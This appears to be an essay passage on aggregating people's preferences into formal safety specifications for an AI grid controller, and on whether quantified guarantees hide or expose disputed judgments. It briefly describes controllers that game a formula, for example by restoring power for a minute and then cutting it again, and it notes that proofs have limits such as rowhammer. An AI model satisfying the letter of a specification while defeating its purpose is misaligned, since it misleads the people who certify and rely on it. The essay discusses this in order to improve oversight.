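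The median resists this kind of manipulation as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. The lenient group could answer 1 in 10 and the median wouldn't move. A group can move the median only by answering on the other side of it, which pushes the result further from what the group wants. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that any rule that looks only at people's favourites, treats everyone alike and never rewards a false answer is a median of their answers and some fixed extra votes. With two extra votes at zero, the median of the five becomes 1 in a million, the same as the minimum. A regulator can therefore make the result more cautious by choosing the extra votes, without giving anybody a reason to lie.

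Preferences about safety aren't always single-peaked, though. If the strictest group can't get a limit it can rely on, it might prefer the most lenient one, so that its members can spend the savings on their own batteries. That group would do better by falsely answering 1 in 1,000. If the middle group would rather have the strictest limit than the most lenient one, majority votes between pairs of limits also form a cycle in which 1 in a million beats 1 in 1,000, which beats 1 in 100,000, which beats 1 in a million.

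The median has another weakness that matters more on the grid. If each resident's answer is counted separately, all 2,000 equipment users can demand zero risk and hardly change the result, because they are 0.2 per cent of the region's residents.

Taking the median of several limits at once can even produce a specification that nobody can meet. Suppose each group wants the limits that fit its favourite plan for protecting equipment users:

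| | Deaths per year | Homes monitored | River damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group wanting neither measure | 2 | 0 | 0 km |
| Group wanting monitoring | 1 | 2,000 | 0 km |
| Group wanting the reservoir | 1.2 | 0 | 30 km |
| Median | 1.2 | 0 | 0 km |

The company can meet any one group's limits but not the medians, because the only ways to bring deaths down to 1.2 are to monitor homes or release water.

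### When majorities contradict one another

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions, where it is harder to blame the arithmetic. Suppose the residents all accept that the controller must never cut power if, and only if, cutting power is harm and harm is never permitted. They then vote on each part:

| | Is cutting power harm? | Is harm never permitted? | Must power never be cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
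| Absolutists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balancers | Yes | No | No |
| Planners | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The balancers think a small harm can be justified if it prevents a bigger one. The planners think a short, announced cut is an inconvenience. Each of the three groups is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict each other. If the specification writers turn the last column into a duty to cut off a district when nothing else will save the grid, no controller can satisfy all three majority judgments.

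Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002) that replacing majority voting with another rule won't remove it. When propositions are connected like these, no rule can simultaneously accept any consistent set of opinions from each person, always give a complete and consistent answer, count everyone equally, and decide every proposition by the same standard of support.

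The table shows why. Exactly two groups support each of the propositions "cutting power is harm", "harm is never permitted" and "power may sometimes be cut", so a rule that counts people equally and treats propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them means saying that cuts are harmless, that harm is sometimes permitted and that power must still never be cut, which contradicts what everyone agreed at the start.

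To resolve this conflict, the company could put only the first two questions to a vote and deduce the third. Power could then never be cut, although two of the three groups disagree. The balancers would also have a reason to lie, because saying that cuts aren't harm would lead to the conclusion they want. Alternatively, the company could ask only whether power may be cut. The majority would say yes, but for incompatible reasons, so the verifier would have no harm predicate.

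Another option is to adopt a clause only if more than two-thirds of people support it. Three clauses adopted this way can't contradict one another, because at least one person must accept all three, and each person's views are consistent. But none of the clauses in the table would pass. For ten clauses that conflict only when taken together, the threshold would have to be 90 per cent, so a long specification would need near-unanimity.

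A verifier needs definitions, so voting on the premises is probably the most workable of these. The company should then show residents what follows from their votes and let them reconsider before anyone switches the controller on.

### Voting on whole specifications

Residents could also vote on complete draft specifications, each of which is consistent, but reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank options A, B and C. Option C wins if each option gets two points for every first place and one for every second. A wins if the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. B wins under a method that compares options in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, ignores the narrowest one.

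Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some problems of this sort are unavoidable. If a rule always yields a complete ranking without cycles, follows unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, then it makes one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last condition should be dropped, so that people's opinions about other options can affect the comparison.

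Near-duplicates are a more practical worry. If 52 per cent of residents prefer a strict specification and 48 per cent a lenient one, a company that wants the lenient one could submit the strict one twice, with slightly different wording. If the strict specification's supporters split evenly between the two versions and the option with the most first choices wins, the lenient one wins with 48 per cent against 26 per cent for each strict version. AI systems can produce thousands of near-identical drafts, so a regulator should pick a voting rule that duplicates can't affect.

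Conitzer and colleagues mainly advise making aggregation an explicit step, and they don't recommend one voting rule for everything. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually blend many people's preferences without deciding how, and some standard methods amount to the points system above, which handles duplicates badly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank the same answers and combining the rankings by a named rule before training starts. They also question whether every rater should count equally, since some have more experience.

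*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines policies instead of specifications. It describes each policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each state, so the set of possible policies forms a geometric shape. A person's favourite tenth of the policies is then a region with a tenth of the shape's volume. This lets voting methods work without a common scale for how strongly people feel.

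### Bargaining over a budget

Instead of voting, the groups could bargain, as ARIA's 2024 call for social scientists suggested. The classic bargaining solution comes from John Nash, who in 1950 proposed choosing the agreement that maximises:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that two parties get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if the talks fail. Nash showed that this is the only solution that leaves no way to help one party without hurting the other, treats identical parties identically, doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and doesn't change when losing options are removed.

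Suppose equipment users and other residents bargain over a safety budget of £10 million. Equipment users want home batteries, the others want stronger power lines, and each side's utility is the number of millions spent on what it wants. If nobody gets anything without a deal, they split the money equally. If the company would spend £4 million on lines even without a deal, only the remaining £6 million is in dispute, so equipment users get £3 million and the others get £7 million. If the law instead guaranteed equipment users £6 million of batteries without a deal, they would get £8 million.

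The solution appeals to specification writers because it doesn't depend on units, so nobody has to say whether an hour without power counts 100 or 10,000 times as much for an equipment user as for a neighbour. But for the same reason, it doesn't account for one side bargaining for its life. Most of the outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail, so whoever chooses that baseline largely determines the result. People who are more afraid of failure also tend to get less, which is unfair to someone on a ventilator.

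### Vetoes for minorities

The aggregation project that ARIA funded under Markus Brill aims to protect minorities without making them bargain. Dong and colleagues propose rules that sort options into those society permits and those it blocks, rather than picking a single winner. The choice among permitted options is left for later. This suits a verifier well, and the paper mentions autonomous energy grids, whose operators decide what the system may do without human approval.

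The paper gives three grounds for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to some minority, or a clearly better option exists. Its most attractive rule, the approval-weighted veto core, covers the first two. A group of objectors can block an option that none of them accepts if:

s / a > the share of options that the group doesn't unanimously rank above it

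Here s is the number of people who object to an option, and a is the number who accept it. If 20 people object and 80 accept, s/a is 25 per cent, so the objectors can block the option if they all prefer more than three-quarters of the alternatives to it. Once objectors outnumber supporters, they can block anything they all reject. Veto power therefore grows gradually with the size of the group and becomes complete for a majority. Whenever the rule blocks an option, it also identifies who blocked it.

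Dong and colleagues compared the rules on data that included 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions and 60 sets of possible kidney recipients. Simple majority voting permitted options that a united minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 ethical cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. A purely proportional veto protected minorities but permitted options that fewer than half of people accepted, in 52 of the ethical cases and all 60 kidney cases. Neither problem occurred with the combined rule in any of the five data sets.

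It still often permitted options that not everyone accepted, even when there was one that everyone did. Adding a filter for clearly better options fixed this, but on the kidney data the filter left hardly more than one option. A controller with only one permitted action has none left if that action becomes impossible.

The veto would also do little for equipment users if everyone in the region voted. Two thousand objectors against 998,000 supporters could veto only 0.2 per cent of the options, so with fewer than 500 options they couldn't block even the worst one. With 10 seats in an assembly of 100, they could block the 11 worst options out of 100, so giving them extra seats matters a great deal under this rule. Whoever controls the list of options can also weaken the veto. If the company added 20 absurd options that everybody hated, the equipment users could block only the bottom 13 of the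 120 options, all of them absurd, and could no longer block any of the options they could block before.

The paper assumes that people answer truthfully and leaves strategic voting to future work. The project has also studied topics other than specifications. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) analyzes two methods of training language models on people's preferences by treating each method as a voting rule.

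### Keeping the disagreement in the specification

A specification doesn't have to settle every dispute. The writers could keep each group's version and require the controller to satisfy them all:

Pr(Hₖ | π, e) ≤ εₖ, for every environment e in E and every group k

Each group then has its own definition of harm, Hₖ, and its own risk limit, εₖ. The verifier has to prove more, but nobody has to decide which group's definition of harm is right.

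Forbidding every plan that any group rejects reduces the number of permitted actions, and the size of the reduction depends on how the groups' objections overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 switching plans and each of ten groups rejects 200 of them. If they all reject the same 200, 800 remain. If their objections are unrelated, about 107 remain. If their objections overlap as little as possible, five groups are enough to forbid every plan. On the first stormy evening, two groups would have been enough, if one never accepted cutting off an equipment user and the other wouldn't accept a 5 per cent chance of a general blackout.

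Weights can soften this by letting the controller act when the specifications that allow an action carry, say, 90 per cent of the total weight. But if the weights are proportional to the number of people behind each specification, the equipment users' version carries only 0.2 per cent, and the controller can act even when that version forbids it. That is a strong reason to keep a few protections, such as a maximum time without power, unweighted and use weights for the rest.

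When the groups' requirements can't all hold at once, a controller can still try to satisfy as many as possible. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) scores systems on this, with partial credit for requirements that hold only some of the time. It ranks systems first by how many requirements keep being met, even if with interruptions, then breaks ties by how many hold permanently from some point on, and then by how many hold the whole time. A system that satisfies ten groups in turn therefore ranks above one that always satisfies nine and never the tenth. This scoring suits ordinary power cuts, which groups can take in turns, but not cuts that would stop someone's ventilator, because that person can't wait for a turn.

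People who can't agree on a compromise can sometimes agree on a lottery. For example, two districts might each refuse to be the one the controller always cuts off, but both accept a coin toss to decide. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* is about finding lotteries that everyone involved would accept. A verifier can check these lotteries because the guarantee allows a policy to choose at random.

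### From a sentence to a formula

Even a unanimous decision usually arrives as a sentence. Suppose the residents agree on this one: "After a power cut, homes with medical equipment must have their power back within 30 minutes, with 99 per cent certainty." Engineers could write it in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and chance, in at least two ways:

Each cut: P≥1 [ G ( cut → P≥0.99 [ F≤30 on ] ) ]
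Whole year: P≥0.99 [ G ( cut → F≤30 on ) ]

G means "at every moment of the year", F≤30 means "at some moment in the next 30 minutes", and P≥0.99 means that what follows in brackets has a probability of at least 99 per cent. The each-cut formula requires that whenever a cut happens, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it ends within 30 minutes. The whole-year formula requires at least a 99 per cent chance that every cut in the year ends within 30 minutes.

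Suppose a home has 100 cuts a year, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of ending within 30 minutes. This satisfies the each-cut formula. But the chance that all 100 end in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, far below the 99 per cent that the whole-year formula requires. To satisfy that formula, the company would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of ending each cut in time.

The whole-year formula can also be the more lenient of the two. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a great storm, after which no home gets its power back for hours, and in all other years every cut ends in time. The whole-year formula holds because 99 per cent of years are fine, but the each-cut formula fails because someone who loses power in the great storm has no chance of getting it back within 30 minutes. The residents' sentence fits both formulas, and I suspect most residents would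 be surprised that they had to choose.

Both formulas require only that the power be on at some moment in the next half-hour, so a controller could satisfy them by restoring it for one minute and cutting it again. Replacing "F≤30 on" with "F≤30 G≤120 on" would require power to return within 30 minutes and then stay on for two hours. The residents never mentioned two hours, so an engineer would have made up that figure.

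Mistakes of this kind carry through to the finished system. *TempoBench* (2025) describes reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm treats a formula in temporal logic without probabilities as the rules of a game between the system and its environment. The algorithm then builds a machine that is guaranteed to follow those rules, even if people meant something else.

### How often language models get the formula wrong

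Language models can now do much of the translating. In nl2spec, a 2023 study of translation into temporal logic, OpenAI's Codex model correctly translated about 44 per cent of 36 deliberately difficult sentences. When people could correct the translation phrase by phrase, the figure rose to about 86 per cent. Verina, a 2025 test by Zhe Ye and colleagues, gave models 189 programming tasks described in ordinary language. The best model succeeded on only about half of them, writing a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict.

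Those models are far behind today's, so these figures don't show current error rates. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic's Claude has proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. This shows how much easier proof has become, but it is weaker evidence about translating residents' wishes, because security properties are often generic. For example, a program should not write outside its own memory, and nobody needs to consult residents to establish that. For most other purposes, no specification exists until somebody writes one, as the title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests.

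Even if a model translates each clause correctly 98 per cent of the time, a specification with 50 clauses has only a 36 per cent chance of being entirely right, assuming the errors are independent.

Better models should keep reducing plain mistakes, such as confusing "within 30 minutes" with "after 30 minutes". But when a sentence has two correct translations, no model can find a single right answer. The residents' sentence fits both the each-cut and whole-year formulas, so whoever wrote an answer key for scoring models on it would have to choose one first. A good translator would notice the ambiguity and ask which meaning was intended.

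### Letting residents check the result

Showing people the formula doesn't work well. In "STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic" (2023), Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann gave 62 people specifications in temporal logic and asked whether each would keep a simulated agent out of harm while it played capture-the-flag. The participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications whether or not they were sound, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

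An AI system's translation of the formula back into plain English is easier to read, but it can hide the problem that people need to see. The each-cut and whole-year formulas could both be translated as the residents' original sentence, and everyone would approve it without knowing which formula it came from.

Asking people about sample scenarios is more promising. Software can search for a case that one formula allows and the other forbids, then describe it without logical notation. Two such questions might be "In an ordinary year your home has 100 short cuts, and one of them lasts 40 minutes. Has the company kept its promise?" and "Once a century, a storm leaves every home with medical equipment without power for six hours. Is that allowed?" Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second wants something like the each-cut formula. If each question halves the number of candidate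 formulas, four questions are enough to choose between 16.

Engineers can also test a specification against controllers that everybody agrees are bad, such as one that restores power for a minute at a time or one that disconnects the whole region so that demand falls to zero. If any of them passes verification, engineers know the formula is wrong without having to read it. Neither method will reveal a harm that no one thought to include. If every candidate formula ignores mobile-phone masts, the search will never produce a scenario in which an equipment user can't call an ambulance, so residents need to be able to write their own scenarios.

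The people who voted for the 30-minute sentence may also disagree about the six-hour storm, with some finding it acceptable and others appalled. In that case they had agreed only on the wording, and the company has to combine their answers again, this time about the storm.

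## Whether mathematical form hides or exposes disputed judgments

Suppose the residents settle their argument about the storm, the engineers finish the proof, and the grid company posts a certificate on its website that reads "Safe with probability 0.999999". That figure depends on a definition of harm, a baseline, an exposure unit, a list of models and a decision about whose losses count for more, but most people will read only the figure. Critics of quantified safety say that such figures lend authority to choices nobody voted on, while supporters of guaranteed-safe AI say that writing the choices down lets people argue about them.

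### The charge against the numbers

The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why officials like such figures. When people distrust their judgment, experts turn to calculations that seem to leave nothing to discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted ever stricter cost-benefit rules because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its dams. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". AI companies are under similar suspicion, so they too have a motive to present a decision as a finding. But a rule that outsiders can check also restrains the insiders who use it. The Corps turned down many proposed projects because their estimated costs exceeded their benefits.

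In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner objected to the word "risk" because people who call something a danger usually want it to stop, whereas people who call it a risk have already begun to weigh it against benefits. Anyone who joins a debate about the acceptable level of risk has conceded that some level is acceptable. Writing a safety requirement as Pr(H) ≤ ε makes the same concession. A resident who thinks that no machine should decide whose ventilator loses power can't express that view as a value of ε. Even ε = 0 would allow a controller that never hurt anyone, and the resident would still object to it.

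Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" (2021) that mathematics alone can't settle what "safe" means. People may be unsure what counts as safe because there is a fact they haven't discovered, because different communities use the word differently, or because the options can't be compared. More data would help only with the first kind of uncertainty, yet a formula draws the same sharp line in all three cases. The paper concludes that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety and not just a means to it. Taken literally, this conclusion would leave a verifier with nothing to check, because the deliberation would never end, so the argument better supports treating every specification as provisional.

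Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, is more concerned about who supplies the numbers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They say that talk of an arms race and human extinction has helped these groups take over life-and-death decisions that ought to be made democratically. Khlaaf and West accept thresholds, and want AI used in defence to meet those that already exist for other critical systems. Their criticism therefore applies to a company that writes its own specification, whether in formulas or in English.

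### The reply from guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that concrete specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can audit and discuss them. A critic can point to the weight that a written specification gives an equipment user's hour and demand a different one. If a neural network has instead learned to cut off poorer districts first by training on engineers' past decisions, perhaps nobody decided that it should, and the critic has no clause to strike out.

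Trained systems can also have written principles, like those that about 1,000 Americans helped to write for one of Anthropic's models. But nobody can prove that such a model follows its principles. The advantage of guaranteed-safe AI therefore comes more from the proof that the system follows its written principles than from having them.

The paper compares this with other dangerous industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind a safety claim and the regulator or society can challenge them. Nuclear power is a good test of that comparison because Americans have argued over published estimates of reactor risk for half a century.

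### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of MIT to direct a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. About 60 people worked on it. They drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. The final version appeared in October 1975, after Congress had split up the old agency and handed regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

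Rasmussen's team put the chance that a reactor core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the executive summary, they compared the risk with everyday and natural dangers. They estimated that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people roughly once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would.

Because the team had published its methods, other scientists could dispute them. A study group of the American Physical Society concluded that the 1974 draft had badly underestimated the cancers that would appear years after an accident, and Rasmussen's team raised the estimate in the final version. Congressman Morris Udall then pressed for an independent review, and the regulator appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its September 1978 report, Lewis's group praised the use of event trees but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too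 high or too low. It found the stated margins of error "greatly understated".

One of the disputed steps illustrates how a judgment can sit unnoticed in the middle of a calculation. Suppose two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in a million. If whatever stops one always stops the other, both will fail one time in 1,000. Where Rasmussen's team had no data to show which was nearer the truth, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes:

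√(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 32,000

Lewis's group found no adequate justification for this method. It was in print, but someone who read only the comparison with meteorites could not have known that it rested partly on taking a middle value.

Lewis's group also called the study "inscrutable", because even specialists struggled to follow a single calculation from beginning to end, and said its executive summary described the contents poorly and was easy to misuse. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. The study's detailed analysis was more useful than its overall risk figure, though far fewer people had read it. The analysis had identified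 small leaks and human error as major dangers, and Lewis's group had complained that regulators were paying them too little attention.

Publication therefore made the estimates contestable, at least for physicists and for campaigners who could afford expert help, though the official review came three years late. It did much less for people who objected to comparing reactors with meteorites at all. Somebody living beside a reactor might object that reactors, unlike meteorites, are built for profit, or that the comparison counted early deaths and left out later cancers. The study also excluded sabotage. A reviewer could point out such omissions but could not show by calculation which dangers people ought to compare. The study did not set an acceptable level of risk either, and left readers to infer from the meteorite comparison that the risk from reactors was acceptable.

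The regulator took up that question after Three Mile Island. It held workshops in 1981, published draft goals for comment and adopted a final version in 1986. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. The goal was for a reactor to add no more than 0.1 per cent to that risk for its neighbours, or about 1 in 2 million a year. Almost anyone can understand this rule and ask why the figure isn't 0.01 per cent. The rule also separates the limit from the estimate of a reactor's risk, so a critic can accept one and reject the other.

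Five appointed commissioners made the final choice, and two of them published separate views. People living near nuclear plants could comment on the draft but had no vote. The numerical goals came 11 years after the risk analysis, and society accepted them mainly in the sense that Congress let them stand. This complicates Khlaaf and West's claim that the early nuclear risk analyses cemented thresholds that society accepted.

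### Judgments that nobody has written down

Guaranteed-safe AI answers some versions of the complaint that numbers hide choices better than others. If the complaint is that the choices are unstated, a verifier improves on both neural networks and executive summaries, because it can't run until somebody has supplied H, E and ε. However, they don't have to give reasons for what they supply.

Judgments can also enter through the world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple's revised thesis warns that even a fully transparent model contains adjustable numbers, and that in areas such as crime both these numbers and the model's structure can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways". The same could happen in a model of the power grid. Suppose repair crews take one hour to reach a rich suburb and five to reach a poor estate with the same number of homes. If the modellers use the average of three hours for both,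 a power cut will look equally bad in either place, and the published numbers will not show that the estate waits five times as long.

When a specification relies on a neural network to recognise harm, the formula around the network may hide the disputed judgments more than it exposes them. A reader who sees the word "harm" in a precise inequality may assume that somebody has defined the word.

### Judgments that few people can read

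Lay people need not worry much about the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check even a very long proof, so people need to trust only that program. The specification and the world model are harder to judge, because no program can check whether they are what people want. In the capture-the-flag experiment, even people trained in formal methods misread short formulas.

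The amount of material also affects how well the public can review it. If a model of the regional grid contained 20,000 assumptions and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 3,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. A company could publish everything without the public learning much from it, as happened in 1975.

Defenders can reply that most citizens don't read company accounts or tax law either, but rely on journalists, unions and charities to do it for them. That is a reasonable answer if those groups have the money and the right to inspect the files. They would also find the files easier to check than the Reactor Safety Study was. Lewis's group had to follow its calculations through printed volumes, whereas a patients' association with a copy of the specification, the world model and the verifier could change a weight from 100 to 10,000 and see whether the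 controller still passed.

A certificate could make this easier by stating what would reverse its conclusion. On the first stormy evening, for example, a simple count of person-hours favoured cutting off the district. An honest summary would add that waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of a general blackout is below 1.7 per cent, or if an equipment user's hour counts more than about 1,000 times as much as anyone else's. Residents could understand both conditions without knowing formal logic, and they could see that the first is a question for an engineer and the second for a politician.

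Security limits how much anyone can publish. A detailed model showing which failures would black out a region could help a saboteur. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple also expected that much of the programme's machine-learning research, planned for a single secure organisation, would not be public by default. A regulator could give vetted reviewers access to the sensitive parts, but residents would then have to trust the reviewers, roughly as they had to trust other people's judgment before there was a formal model.

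### Judgments that people can read but not change

A resident may understand a limit perfectly and still have no way to change it. Stating the limit mathematically doesn't give them one, and could make the limit harder to change. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that the cost of a good specification is spread over time, since developers can verify each new AI system against it at little extra cost. But the more systems rely on one specification, the more proofs somebody must redo when it changes. A company that would have to pay for those proofs has a reason to describe a disputed clause as settled.

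International agreements involve the same trade-off. The paper compares proof certificates to the inspections that helped make nuclear treaties possible, because countries that distrust one another could all use the certificates to check that an AI system meets a specification. But if changing the specification required every signatory's consent, a poor definition of harm could last for decades.

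The Safeguarded AI programme recognised part of the danger when it warned about specifications that not all affected people had informed. Dalrymple's revised thesis proposed research on deliberation, as well as a diverse board inside the programme's machine-learning organisation to decide what to publish or release. The board's sole mission would have been to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceeded the risks, but the plan for it ended when the £18 million grant was cancelled. Requiring only that affected people inform a specification is also a weak standard, because a company could interview all 2,000 equipment users and still choose the limit it had wanted from the start.

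People have also questioned who oversees ARIA, the programme's funder. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had a clear conflict of interest after taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair. She asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence. None of this shows that anyone has improperly influenced a specification, but expressing one mathematically is unlikely to persuade people who distrust its sponsors.

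### What the word "guaranteed" promises

Andrew Dickson challenged the promise that proofs can guarantee AI safety in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make a dangerous pathogen. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dickson concluded that people should be very sceptical of claims that such proofs will soon give strong protection against the major threats from AI.

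*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the gap with an attack on computer memory called rowhammer. Someone might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change a particular memory cell. But the program can still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. The proof is valid, but real transistors don't behave exactly like those in the diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, don't ask for proofs. They say the danger is so large and so obvious that demanding certainty misses the point.

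One reply to Dickson was that guaranteed-safe AI requires only a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson found this reply inadequate. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the position paper, had argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent machine "can't do what's provably impossible", which sounds like a promise of certainty. A weak limit also offers little protection against an attacker searching for a flaw. Few people would be reassured by a proof that a synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen at most 1 per cent of the time. Dickson added that proving even a weak limit would require almost as detailed a model as proving a strong one.

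Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general complaint that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then the world must be predictable enough for people to build a sufficiently accurate model.

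The point about explicit beliefs is sound, but it supports calling the approach transparent rather than guaranteed. Including uncertainty helps with doubts that the modellers have thought of, but an unknown route to harm like rowhammer would be missing from both the model and its stated uncertainty. The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest of the three. Knowing enough to make a dangerous plan doesn't mean knowing enough to verify safety, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose the conditions that suit it, while a verifier has to cover every route to harm.

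Dickson's objection is strong for pathogens and hackers but much weaker for storms, which don't adapt to exploit flaws in a model. A proven limit of 1 per cent on the probability of some kind of power cut could be well worth having.

The word "guarantee" would mislead even if the world were simple, because under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition a guarantee may be an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Somebody who bought a controller with a guarantee would hardly expect that. Dalrymple's revised thesis explicitly widened the programme to include such estimates.

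The phrase "safe with probability 0.999999" also leaves out the assumption that the model is correct, although errors in the model can easily add more risk than the certificate states. This complaint is better founded than the others and also the easiest to address. The company could write, "In every situation our model covers, the chance of the harms listed here is at most one in a million a year."

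### Parliament and the missing definitions

Better wording would show residents which choices they are living under, but someone still needs the right to make those choices. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee holds that the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament.

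The committee's argument starts from the weakness of voluntary arrangements. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator. It can't count on seeing a model before release, or on a company acting when they disagree about the model's safety. The committee also wants powers to access models, verify companies' claims and stop a deployment. Putting the definitions first makes sense, because an official with the power to stop an AI system needs to know what level of danger justifies stopping it.

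Twelve days after the committee published its report, its chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who offered four principles as the start of a conversation. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), they are human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. Byrne said they echoed much of the report. But none of them defines a harm or sets a threshold, and independent experts can't verify that a risk is acceptable until someone defines "acceptable". Burnham's answer wasn't the government's formal reply, which is normally due within two months of a report. Before the report came out, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had written to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

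The case for Parliament is that voters can remove the people who decide. That matters most for choices with no technical answer, such as whether an hour without power should count for more when someone depends on a ventilator. But elections give voters little control over such choices, since few people choose a government for how it weighs power cuts, and people who rely on medical equipment are too few to swing an election. A government that sets the limits will also be under pressure to keep them loose, because AI is expected to bring economic gains. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

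Politicians would also have to start with the list of harms rather than the numbers. Rough (2026) notes in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* that people still disagree about what the risks are, as well as how likely they are.

### Experts, companies and treaties

An expert regulator can work through more detail than Parliament and revise a number without waiting for a new law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that sector regulators should have enough money and power to do their job, and that the first AI bill needn't cover everything. This approach would suit the grid, where the energy regulator already knows the engineering. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that although many regulators deal with some harms from AI, no single body co-ordinates them. If the controller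 used medical data to choose which homes to cut off, the energy, health and privacy regulators could each leave the decision to the others.

Experts also have no special authority over values. The American nuclear regulator could calculate what 0.1 per cent meant, but could not use nuclear physics to show that it was the right figure.

Companies know their own systems best and can change a limit quickly. The Tony Blair Institute lists this difference in knowledge among the things that make enforcement hard. It is a good reason to require companies to supply the evidence, but not to let them choose the standard, because they profit from risks that other people bear. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee asked whether companies should even decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent tests.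 According to Burnham, some people in the leading companies now say governments have to intervene.

International agreement has the best claim to set the limit where a failure in one country could kill people in another. Most companies that build the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, so a British limit wouldn't bind them at home. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Thresholds* proposed that governments' AI safety institutes and industry develop thresholds through a shared research programme, with help from bodies such as the OECD.

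The campaign group ControlAI says that governments agreed in Seoul to identify thresholds for unacceptable risk. It wants a regulator to enforce outright prohibitions, including one on AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Countries might find it easier to agree on prohibitions like this than on a value of ε, and prohibitions also answer Winner's complaint that talk of risk leaves no way to say no. But countries would still have to agree on how to define and recognise a forbidden system. The UK committee is gathering evidence on a global convention for 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies.

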